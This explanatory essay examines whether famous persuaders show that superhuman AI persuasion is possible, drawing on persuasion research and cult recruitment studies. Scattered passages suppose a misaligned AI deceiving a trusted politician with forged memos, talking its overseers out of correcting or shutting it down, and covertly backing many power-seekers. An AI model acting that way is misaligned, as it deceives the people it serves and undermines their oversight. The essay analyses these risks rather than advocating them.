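# Cult leaders, con artists and demagogues as evidence that superhuman persuasion is possible

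## What counts as persuasive power, and how can it be measured?

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more strongly or more reliably than the best human persuaders can. AI safety researchers worry that an AI with this ability could sway elections, defraud people in large numbers, or talk its overseers out of correcting it. Those who expect such an AI often appeal to history. Cult leaders have led followers to give up their homes and sometimes their lives, con artists have emptied the bank accounts of cautious people, demagogues have won over whole countries, and a few negotiators have a reputation for getting almost anyone to agree. They argue that these cases show extreme persuasive power exists, and that a more capable machine might have at least as much. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because it has already happened.

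The argument depends on what the famous persuaders actually did, and stories about them are poor evidence of that. A biography will record that a man had nine hundred followers, but seldom how many people he approached, how many of them were already looking for someone to follow, or what happened to those who tried to leave. Separating these factors takes some definitions and a little arithmetic, mostly from philosophers and from economists who study advertising and elections.

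### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

In *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) count a message as persuasive when its sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, but they exclude payment and outright coercion. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, use a definition from communication research that also covers messages that only reinforce what someone already thinks. By this wider definition, a speaker who strengthens supporters' existing views has persuaded them.

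*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study treats deception as the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

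Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. That description fits a swindle well but not nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, the target can hardly fail to notice. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, somewhere between argument and force. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, but still doesn't believe that the drug is the best course.

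Coercion is further along the same spectrum. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. It distinguishes threats, which are proposals to make someone worse off if they refuse, from offers, which are proposals to make them better off if they accept, as in ordinary trade. But whether a proposal makes someone worse off depends on the baseline, which a persuader can sometimes change. Kiener cites the philosopher Zimmerman's case of an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. The proposal looks like an offer, but Zimmerman calls it coercive. A group that takes over its members' savings and then offers them food and a bed is doing much the same thing.

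The boundary matters because threats and bribes change behaviour without changing minds. A robbery victim hands over a wallet without changing their opinion of the robber. Once the threat or payment ends, the behaviour usually does too. So when a crowd attends a rally for fear of the police, or a negotiator closes a deal by raising the price, that doesn't show that words alone could have got the same result.

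False promises of payment and empty threats are awkward to classify because they resemble payment and coercion but consist only of words. The victim of a confidence trick, for example, typically believes that a trade is under way, but the "profits" exist only in what the trickster has said. Such cases belong with deception, so a persuader who has no money and no means of force can still gain some of the influence that both provide.

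### The persuasive effect

A persuader's influence is usually measured by the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average attitude or behaviour, in percentage points, between people who met the persuader and a control group who did not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for AI and several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Average agreement ended up 8.3 points higher among people who talked with elite competitive debaters than in the control group.

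That average could mean that every listener moved by about eight points, or that one in ten moved by 83 while the rest stayed put. In the same research, between 24% and 34% of the initial opponents who talked with human persuaders ended up supporting the proposal, depending on the class of persuader. Those percentages look far more dramatic than the 8-point effect, but they aren't comparable to it because they are raw shares of opponents, with no control group subtracted.

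Stories about great persuaders lack a control group. Gregory Martin, who studies cable news, illustrated the problem in an interview with the Niskanen Center. The audience of the conservative channel Fox News has roughly twice the proportion of Republicans that CNN's does, but many of those viewers chose Fox because they were already conservative, so the difference isn't all due to Fox's influence. Gurus also attract people who already lean toward their views, which partly explains why their disciples agree with them.

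What researchers ask people to do also matters. Schoenegger and colleagues note that self-reported attitudes and intentions carry fairly large measurement errors, and they instead had persuaders steer paid quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers, so that being persuaded could cost the quiz-taker money. Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs on a 0–100 scale, then asked participants for a commitment in principle and a commitment of money. The acts that made cult leaders notorious required far greater sacrifices than agreeing with a stranger during a survey, and no researcher could ethically ask participants for them.

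Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often an AI used manipulative cues and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes. A biography's long list of a leader's techniques is therefore weak evidence that those techniques persuaded people.

### The persuasion rate

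A small effect on a whole population can conceal a large effect on the few people a message reached. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced the persuasion rate to deal with this. It is the share of those exposed to a message, and not already convinced, who changed their behaviour because of it. In its general form the rate, f, in percent, is

f = 100 × [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)]

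where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do the thing in question, eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a campaign that posts leaflets urging people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treatment group receives a leaflet, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a treatment group of 1,000 people, 100 get the leaflet, 20 of those would otherwise have stayed at home, and 10 of the 20 vote.

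An estimate of persuasive power can depend heavily on who counts as the audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies had not, and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The same shift in votes means that Fox convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers if the audience is everyone who recalled watching in the past week, but 11 to 28% if it is only those whose diaries showed at least one full half-hour of viewing.

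Rates for ordinary persuasion vary widely. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table, door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 persuaded 15.6% of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted, while mailed cards in the same election persuaded about 1%. Two door-to-door charity appeals got money from 11% and 30% of the households they reached. Reviews of advertising experiments conclude that a large share of advertisements have no detectable effect on sales. These rates are for small requests, so they are little help in estimating how many people would agree to a large one, such as handing over a house.

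DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate depends on the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believed. Even a single channel's effect can change over time. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that Fox's influence on presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the standard formula often overstates the true causal rate, so it seems safest to treat the figures above as rough and, if anything, too high.

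### From one conversation to a following

Neither measure yet explains how anyone comes to have a thousand devotees. For that it helps to split a following into four factors:

followers = people reached × susceptible share × success among the susceptible × share retained

The susceptible share is the fraction of the people reached whom a given persuader could move at all. Suppose a preacher reaches 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are susceptible. The preacher wins over 20% of those 1,000, and half of these 200 converts stay, leaving 100 followers. A second preacher is twice as effective with each susceptible person but meets only 500 people, of whom five are susceptible, two join and one stays.

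| | First preacher | Second preacher | Second preacher, choosing whom to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Susceptible share | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Success among the susceptible | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Share retained | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Followers | 100 | 1 | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why fame can be a misleading measure of persuasive skill. The first preacher would be remembered as a great persuader and the second would be forgotten, even though the second is better at persuading. In the last column, the second preacher is no more skilled but holds the same 500 meetings in places where one person in five is receptive, and the following grows twentyfold. Greater skill could add much less, because success among the susceptible cannot exceed 100%. Starting from the first preacher's 20%, perfect skill would multiply the following by five. Reach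 is limited only by the world's population.

Multiplying also means that a failure at any one stage spoils the rest. A summary from The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on public campaigns, describes a model of persuasion with twelve steps, each of which depends on success at all the earlier ones. If 80% of the people who reach each step get through it, only about 7% get through all twelve.

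The four factors are not fully independent, which gives defenders of the great persuaders a fair objection. A gifted speaker may persuade people whom a dull one could not, which raises the susceptible share as well as the success rate. Followers also recruit, so early success can increase later reach. Skill can still be important, but the breakdown shows that we can't judge how skilled a persuader was from the size of their following alone.

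### The persuaders nobody remembers

The historical record also suffers from survivorship bias, because we hear about the persuaders who succeeded and the people they won over, but rarely about the failures and refusals. Suppose 10,000 would-be prophets have equal ability, and each has a one in a thousand chance of meeting the right audience at the right moment. About ten will found movements. Their biographers will find a compelling voice and an uncanny feel for people, but nobody will interview the other 9,990, many of whom had the same qualities.

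The same filter applies to audiences. The first preacher in the table has 100 followers who can testify that the preacher was irresistible. Another 100 people joined and left, 800 susceptible people heard the message and declined, and 99,000 would never have been persuaded. Former members sometimes write memoirs, but people who walked past had no experience worth recording.

If someone once talked a sceptical stranger into ruin within an hour, then such persuasion is possible, however many others tried and failed. Survivorship bias affects what else the case is evidence of, especially whether the persuader could have done it again with a person picked at random. The record can also understate persuaders' success, because successful frauds stay hidden when victims are too ashamed to report them.

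### Four levers

A lever here is any means a persuader uses to get results, and four recur in accounts of extreme persuasion. Target selection means finding or filtering for the people most likely to comply and focusing effort on them. It accounts for the difference between the last two columns of the table. Isolation means cutting a person off from others who might contradict the persuader. It can raise the success rate, and it probably improves retention even more, since friends and relatives are the people most likely to talk someone into leaving.

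A persuader who has more than a canvasser's few minutes on a doorstep can ask for a little at first and more later, and learn from each response. Social proof is the tendency to treat what other people seem to believe or do as evidence of what is right. A newcomer in a room where everyone else seems convinced has some reason to wonder what they know, and this can work even if the others are insincere.

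## How does the argument from great persuaders to superhuman AI run, and what do sceptics answer?

Few people on either side of the debate deny that luck, timing and willing audiences helped the famous persuaders. They disagree about how much skill is left after subtracting that help, and about whether a machine could have more of it. The case for superhuman persuasion, pieced together from several people who make it, runs roughly as follows:

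1. Some people have persuaded others to an extraordinary degree.
2. They did it through skill, an ordinary human ability that some people have more of than others.
3. The best humans are unlikely to be at the limit of what that skill can achieve.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could learn any skill that humans can learn, and take it further.
5. Such an AI could therefore out-persuade the best humans.
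6. It would not have to beat them by much to be dangerous.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, makes most of this case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He thinks persuasion is a normal skill that some people learn from fewer social encounters than others, and that it would be odd if an AI could invent starships but not learn to persuade. His conclusion is tentative. The scenario's team only "weakly" predicted that superhuman persuasion is possible, and he thinks their story would turn out much the same without it. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes treats what the most charismatic humans can do, given plenty of time with a target and information about them, as a lower bound on what is possible.

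### From one success to a repeatable skill

The historical cases have to support the first two steps, and some of them are weak evidence. Rasputin, a Siberian peasant and self-styled holy man, gained great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina. But the couple believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated, and the Tsar was easily led. Other people at court saw what was happening, and a group of them murdered him.

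Rasputin's career proves that one persuader could win over one couple at one moment. An AI that talked its way out of human control would have to win over people it hadn't picked, such as the particular engineers able to shut it down. Birds are a much better existence proof for flight than Rasputin is for superhuman persuasion, because any healthy bird can fly repeatedly, while nobody saw Rasputin win over a second royal family.

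Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, supposedly had a "reality distortion field" that made people believe whatever he told them. He used it mainly to sell computers and phones that many people turned out to want anyway, and it had little visible effect on the rest of the world. Bill Clinton is a stronger example because he repeatedly won elections, first in Arkansas and then nationally. But he lost the governorship in 1980 after one term, and he won the presidency twice with less than half of the popular vote each time.

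Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in a single political environment, so there are hardly any cases of one doing it again under different conditions. Sceptics say this is what we would expect if each was the right person at the right moment. Salespeople do get to repeat their performance, but sceptics suspect that beyond a fairly low level of competence, their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

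The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that dictators were unusually intent on gaining power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such ambition is much more common among dictators than among people in general, which suggests that trying makes a difference. This seems right, but the essay also concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Ambition may lead people to seek power without making them more persuasive, and luck may then decide which of them succeed.

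### Does a bell curve tell us where the ceiling is?

For the third step, Alexander compares Clinton with the sprinter Usain Bolt. He argues that both are freakish talents at the far end of a bell curve, in which most people are near the average and fewer and fewer are found further from it. If a law of nature capped running at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and none would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so his speed probably reflects how many humans there are to draw a champion from. The universe's speed limit is roughly ten million times higher than Bolt's speed. Alexander concludes that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of charisma were exactly at Clinton's level.

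The statistics behind this are sound. In a perfect bell curve, about eight of the world's eight billion people would be more than six standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the average, and the single best would typically be at about 6.4. With ten times as many people, the best would be at about 6.7. The record could therefore rise with the size of the population, without any change in human nature.

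But the lack of bunching only rules out a ceiling at or very near the human record. If the limit were 10% above Clinton, people's charisma could still be distributed as it is now. We also don't know that charisma follows a bell curve. Charisma, unlike speed, has no natural units, and when psychologists turn people's ranks into scores, as they do for IQ, they design the scale to produce a bell curve.

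Sceptics also argue that persuasion has a fairly low skill ceiling, the point beyond which more ability no longer improves performance. The ceiling in noughts and crosses is very low, since a careful child can force a draw against a genius. In chess it is high enough for a small elite to beat everyone else, and for machines to beat the elite. But chess, they argue, has fixed rules and a clear result, whereas a persuader works in a noisy social environment on people who may be actively resisting.

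The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that machines overtook humans at chess because speed matters much more in chess than in most real-world tasks. They think that humans are already close to the limit in some areas, including persuasion, and that chance causes most of the remaining failures there. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

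That last condition is important. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted attitudes further than elite debaters could in short text conversations about policy, so the best humans had not reached the limit of persuasion for requests of that kind. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that tests of AI persuasion tend to ask people to give up little or nothing. In one of their examples, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. They admit that their prediction is imprecise because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Patience might be one of an AI's main advantages, so with a generous allowance the prediction would rule out much less.

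Comparing persuasion to sprinting also leaves out the listener. A car beats Bolt by using wheels instead of legs. A machine can replace the speaker, but it still has to persuade a human being with limited attention and, often, good reasons to refuse. If the listener limits persuasion, how far the speaker is from the average matters less.

### Can one speaker combine everyone's talents?

The fourth step relies on combining existing kinds of charisma. Alexander lists several sorts of persuasive people, including the charming Clinton, the strategist Dominic Cummings, the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck, the guru-like Jobs and the singer Taylor Swift, and suggests that a superintelligent AI could at least combine their skills. He adds that a reader who wouldn't have fallen for Jobs would have fallen for someone else, perhaps a favourite writer. If nearly everyone is susceptible to some persuader,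 a speaker with all their styles could persuade most people.

How much an AI would gain by combining persuaders' styles depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders each appeal to 5% of people. If their audiences are separate, someone with all ten styles appeals to 50%. If the audiences overlap at random, the figure is about 40%, and if the same credulous 5% fall for all ten, it is still 5%. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for great persuaders.

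Combining styles is also difficult in practice because they can conflict. A speaker can't be a remote genius and a cosy confidant in the same speech. Politicians who want to please everyone tend to be vague, which lets each listener hear agreement. Combining styles would work much better in private conversations, where an AI could present itself differently to each person, although it would first have to find out which style suited each one.

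Tailoring arguments to individuals also has a drawback, because an argument that appeals to only one person does not spread to others. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that much persuasion happens in two stages. Some people hear a message from the media or the government, and then they convince others.

Some of the talents on Alexander's list may also depend on who has them. Bismarck had an army behind him, and Swift's fans already adore her. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that words that work for a large, frightening man may fail when they come from a small child, or from something the listener believes is an AI.

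Even if the combination works as intended, it makes an AI persuasive to more people without necessarily moving any of them further than their best-matched human persuader would. Of the four factors behind a following, it raises the susceptible share. That could still matter a great deal, because a human cult leader has to look for suitable followers, while an AI with many styles could adapt to whoever was there.

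### Imitate, then improve

In another version of the fourth step, developers would train an AI to imitate the best human persuaders and then remove their weaknesses. The AI would never get tired or lose its temper, and it would notice every hesitation in a reply. It could think for as long as needed before each sentence and rehearse many possible conversations with simulated listeners before having the real one. People who find this convincing think it absurd to suppose that none of these changes would make the AI more persuasive.

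Some of them surely would. It is harder to say how much the rehearsals would help, because they can be no better than the simulated listeners. A chess program can compute every move its opponent could make, but a simulated person is only a guess at how the real one would respond, and small errors in that guess can add up over a long conversation.

An AI could also practise on real people. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with each participant reporting their opinions afterwards. That is far more practice than any human persuader has had. But as she notes, the opinions people report straight after a conversation may not last, and may not be what they really believe. Follow-up surveys would help with the first problem but slow the feedback. An AI trained this way might become very good at changing survey answers and still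 have learned little about getting someone to give up a home or a family. Each attempt at that would take months and yield one result.

Another objection is that evolution has already optimised humans for persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on persuading one another but very little on mathematics, so AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. The commenter had doubts about this, because language models could already write good legal arguments. Barnes adds that our ancestors were also under pressure to resist manipulation, so few easy tricks should be left to find.

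This is a reason to expect improvement to be hard, but it is only weak evidence that humans are at the limit, since evolution was limited to a brain that has to answer within seconds and can hold one conversation at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues' result also counts against the strong form of the objection, at least for written arguments about policy.

### Vigilant listeners

Mercier gives the most developed account of why the listener might be the obstacle to persuasion. He argues that senders and receivers must both benefit from communication on average. Otherwise senders would evolve to stop sending and receivers to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight. If humans had been easy to fool, they would have ended up ignoring each other.

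Mercier argues that humans could become more open to what others tell them because they also became better at checking it, a combination he calls open vigilance. He rejects the common picture of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly became more sceptical. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to something to help them. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was similar, then humans have become more open over time. People check a claim by comparing it with what they already believe, weighing the arguments for it, and considering whether they have reason to trust the source. When they can't do any of this, they mostly keep the opinion they had.

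Mercier thinks a flood of slick AI content would make people more stubborn. He also thinks attention is scarcer than eloquence. An AI might write a more persuasive book than any human could, but hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He thinks professional journalists have already made most of the possible gains in persuasive writing, and that they are further ahead of untrained writers than the best conceivable AI would be ahead of them.

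Mercier, who said he knew little about language models, conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to every reader of his books and answer their particular objections. But Mercier couldn't see how to do that for large numbers of people, who have little time to spare. Chatbots remove the limit on the persuader's time. Listeners' time is still limited, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

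Vigilance also protects people less against persuaders they trust. Barnes accepts that the evolutionary argument holds for short interactions with people we have no reason to trust, but she expects someone close to have a much larger effect. She suggests that months with an AI companion might influence a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse would. If people judge whom to believe by past reliability, as Mercier thinks, they would already be inclined to believe an adviser who has been right for a year.

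### Would a slight advantage be enough?

The sixth step relies on this kind of trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), another online essay, argues that people go wrong by imagining a persuasive AI as a salesman. Its main example is a busy politician whose AI has often given surprisingly good advice. One day the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The AI doesn't have to persuade anybody of something as crazy as 1 + 1 = 3, because this claim is no stranger than many true things it has said. The staff memos that seem to confirm the claim came from the same AI, and the politician has every incentive to believe it.

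This seems plausible, and it doesn't require much eloquence. The AI has gained an exceptional position, mostly by giving good advice, and an ordinary human adviser in the same position could do a lot of damage too. People who worry about the outcome can reasonably reply that they don't care whether we call it persuasion. But the argument then no longer needs Clinton or Jobs as examples, and the evidence about charismatic leaders is largely irrelevant to it.

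*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes a different route, in which an AI that wanted power would support many ambitious humans at once and put more effort into those who made progress. If success depends mainly on being in the right place at the right time, as the sceptics argue, then a persuader that can be in thousands of places has an advantage over an equally talented one that can't.

The essay also reports the best answer to this, which came from a friend of its writer. People who notice an attempt to gain power begin to push back while it is still going on, whereas a computer system stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. Thousands of attempts would give people thousands of chances to notice, and rival power-seekers would also try to stop each other. Whether a slight advantage is enough may therefore depend more on how well the attempts stay hidden than on the persuader's skill.

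### Five levels of superpersuasion

Each side often argues against a position the other doesn't hold. A five-level scale, whose fourth level has two versions, makes this easier to see.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesperson |
| 2. Ordinary human | Do as well as an acquaintance who badly wants something, or the top seller at a local car dealer |
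| 3. Charismatic leader | Match history's most persuasive people, and get some listeners to devote their lives to a new cause |
| 4a. Personalised leader | Do this to very many people at once, approaching each differently but with a single goal |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things that are wholly out of character, by means they can't understand |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make anyone carry out any action that is physically possible for them |

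The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. That is a good argument against the fifth level, and perhaps against the more extreme forms of 4b. Alexander isn't defending either, so he and Caplan could both be right. He means one, two or three steps beyond Steve Jobs, on a line that starts with an ordinary person and passes through a really good salesman. He complains that people turn this claim into a godlike power of hypnosis and then dismiss it.

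Believers sometimes also mention AI-box role-plays, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another, who plays its guard, into releasing it. But the players know it is a game, so the results are weak evidence about real guards.

The main disagreement begins at the third level. Alexander sees it as a point on a scale of ability that a better learner would reach and pass. Many sceptics doubt that reaching it depends mainly on ability. If great leaders owed their followings to the circumstances of their time, a thousand copies of one of them would mostly go unheard, and so would an AI with the same talents. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that persuasiveness may level off not far above the most charismatic humans, because words alone seldom move people and attention is hard to get.

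At 4a the two sides disagree about reach and tailoring. An AI could reach this level by holding a great many conversations at once, even if it were never more persuasive than the best human in any one of them. A sceptic of this has to argue that people won't listen for long enough, or that individual tailoring adds little. Advertisers and political campaigns already adapt their messages to different groups, and if people differ in only a hundred or so ways that matter, adapting to each individual might hardly improve on that. To reach 4b, an AI would have to find some way of influencing people that no human persuader has discovered, and we can't learn from the record of human persuaders whether one exists.

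## What did cult leaders do to win and keep followers?

Cult leaders are the usual examples of the third level on that scale, where a persuader gets people to devote their lives to a new cause. But "cult" is a loose word and mostly an insult. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 people died at the Jonestown settlement in Guyana, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC about several religious movements, including a made-up one. One in ten claimed to have heard of the made-up movement, and over a quarter disliked it (Barker 1986, *Religious Movements*). "High-demand group" is a more useful term for a group that claims extensive control over its members' time, money, relationships and beliefs.

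The evidence on how cult leaders recruited followers is much better than the evidence on how they kept them. Sociologists have observed recruitment in several groups and counted who joined. They rely mostly on accounts from former members, court cases and studies of prisoners to learn what happened after people joined.

### Counting the people who said no

The best count comes from a study of the Unification Church, a movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers regard him as the Messiah. In the 1970s many parents and journalists believed that the "Moonies" brainwashed young people. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, wanted to know why a man with a good history degree from Cambridge would spend long hours selling flowers in the street for Moon. She interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for at least eight hours, gave questionnaires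 to members and control groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time.

For the study that became her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker also tracked more than a thousand people who accepted an invitation to one of the movement's residential workshops in or near London in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984) puts the share who were still full-time members after two years at 4%.

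The workshop guests were already a select group, because most people who encountered the movement never attended a workshop. A scholar quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* estimates that fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. If nearly all lasting members came through a workshop, 40 lasting members would correspond to more than 8,000 visitors.

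| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Visited a centre at least once | more than 8,000 (inferred) |
| Attended a residential workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | about 100 |
| Still full-time members two years later | about 40 |

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States at about the same time. He followed 104 people through three weeks of Unification workshops. About seven in ten left after the first weekend, and nine joined. Those who joined liked the group about as much as those who dropped out late, but had weaker ties to people outside it.

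With losses on this scale, the movement stayed small. Barker estimates that it never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 people may have passed through it during the 1970s. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners complained to the station that they had seen Moonies on every busy shopping street.

Critics of Barker find it remarkable that 4% of the people who attended a short workshop were still giving their whole lives to the movement two years later. By comparison, only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings answered the call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs and families. The critics have a point about the size of the sacrifice, which far exceeds anything in the experiments on canvassing or policy debates. But workshop guests had already given up a weekend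 to hear more, so visitors to the movement's centres are a fairer match for Graham's audience, and fewer than 0.5% of them stayed.

London may also have been a mild case. In California, where the movement's recruiters often concealed who they were, the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti spent a weekend at a training camp under an assumed identity. She reports in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984) that she found none of the brainwashing she had expected, but that the members' friendliness and attention influenced her more than she liked. Recruiters constantly complimented guests (someone in Liverpool once told Barker that she had a beautiful nose) and never left them alone.

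### Conversion through friends

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) is an earlier sociological study of the same movement, from when almost nobody in America had heard of it. It disguises the movement's name and calls its missionary "Miss Lee". She arrived from Korea in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963 she had about twenty, and by the end of 1964 more than 150. The movement's messiah was in Korea, so Miss Lee and her converts had to persuade people without him.

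Lofland and Stark concluded that people converted when seven conditions came together:

1. They felt a lasting and painful gap between their lives and what they wanted.
2. They tended to look for religious solutions to their problems.
3. They had found no satisfactory answer in existing churches and saw themselves as seekers.
4. They had reached a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of their studies.
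5. They formed a bond of affection with at least one member.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none that got in the way.
7. They spent time with committed members every day, usually by living with them.

The people the group could win were under tension, seeking, and at a turning point in their lives. They are the susceptible share described in the first section. The group did not create these conditions, but its members could look for people who met them by posing as fellow seekers at other religious gatherings. The group could also supply friendship and daily contact. Converts often grew fond of members while they still thought the doctrine was strange, and Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

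Ties to people outside the group, by contrast, drew followers away. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine, but his wife could not, and he would have had to choose between her and the group. One night he came to a prayer meeting in tears and announced that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. His wife had not refuted any of it, and he stopped believing it only months later.

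The seven conditions fit all 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information, but this is a weak test because they built the model from the same people. They also could not say how many others met the first four conditions and never converted. Snow and Phillips tested the model on an American Buddhist movement in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980) and found little support for it as a whole. Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies of different groups and found that, of the seven conditions, only affection for members and intensive contact with them seemed indispensable.

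The most striking figures come from the Mormons, a much larger and more conventional church. In 1980 Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published data from a Mormon mission in the American Northwest. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one approach in a thousand led to a conversion. When they met someone at the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, about one meeting in two did. *Networks and Religion* (2014) explains that ordinary members did most of the recruiting, and that the church advised them to make friends first and avoid or play down religion until later.

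The missionaries' eloquence explains almost none of this 500-fold difference, since the same missionaries made both kinds of visit. Friendship doesn't explain all of it either, because members presumably arranged such meetings only for friends who already seemed interested, so selection accounts for a good deal of the one-in-two success rate.

### Lessons from Chinese prisons

Theories of how groups keep their members began with studies of prisoners. After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they put many prisoners and students through a programme that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called thought reform. The psychologist Edgar Schein studied similar methods, which he called coercive persuasion, among American prisoners. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2019) lists the usual ingredients of such programmes as harsh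 punishment, forced confessions, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine.

Lifton identified eight features of a setting that aims at total control:

- The leaders control what people see and hear.
- They stage events that seem spontaneous or providential.
- They demand an impossible purity.
- They require constant confession.
- They treat their doctrine as beyond question.
- They replace ordinary words with jargon that cuts thinking short.
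- They put the doctrine above members' own experience.
- They claim the right to decide who deserves to exist.

The programmes changed prisoners' words and behaviour much more than their beliefs, and the changes often did not last. When the Korean War ended, 21 of the more than 4,000 surviving American prisoners refused to go home. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, also points out that the classic studies covered few people. Lifton interviewed 40 and described only 11 in detail, and Schein's original work used 15 American civilians.

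Schein found that the strongest influence on a prisoner was usually a cellmate who had already reformed and with whom the prisoner came to identify. Interrogators could force prisoners to confess, but it took a fellow prisoner to make the new beliefs seem like ones that people like them might hold. This finding helps to explain later groups.

### What keeps a member from leaving

High-demand groups seldom confine members physically, at least at first, so their leaders need other ways to keep them. Leaders usually isolate members early. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment* gives the example of the Hare Krishna movement, which expects converts to stop associating with non-devotees. Converts say that the warmth among devotees is a major attraction. Leaving becomes harder because members would lose their friends in the group and have none outside it to turn to.

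A group can isolate its members by filling their time, without forbidding anything. At Unification workshops, recruiters woke the guests early for walks and sports before breakfast, then filled the rest of the day with lectures and discussions. Galanter saw leaders put enough members in each small group that the groups rarely discussed doubts. Critics claimed that the guests were too short of sleep to think clearly. Barker saw no sign of this, but it would have been hard to notice because the guests had few chances for a long private conversation. Nobody seems to have measured how much lost sleep adds to the effect of the other methods.

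Confession makes people accuse themselves in front of others, and it is awkward for them to defend a part of themselves they have just denounced. It also gives leaders private information they can use later. Zablocki (2005) describes a typical cycle in which members confess, receive instruction, and then have to produce a better confession, while the group swings unpredictably between attacking and accepting them. Members value the group's approval more because they can't count on it.

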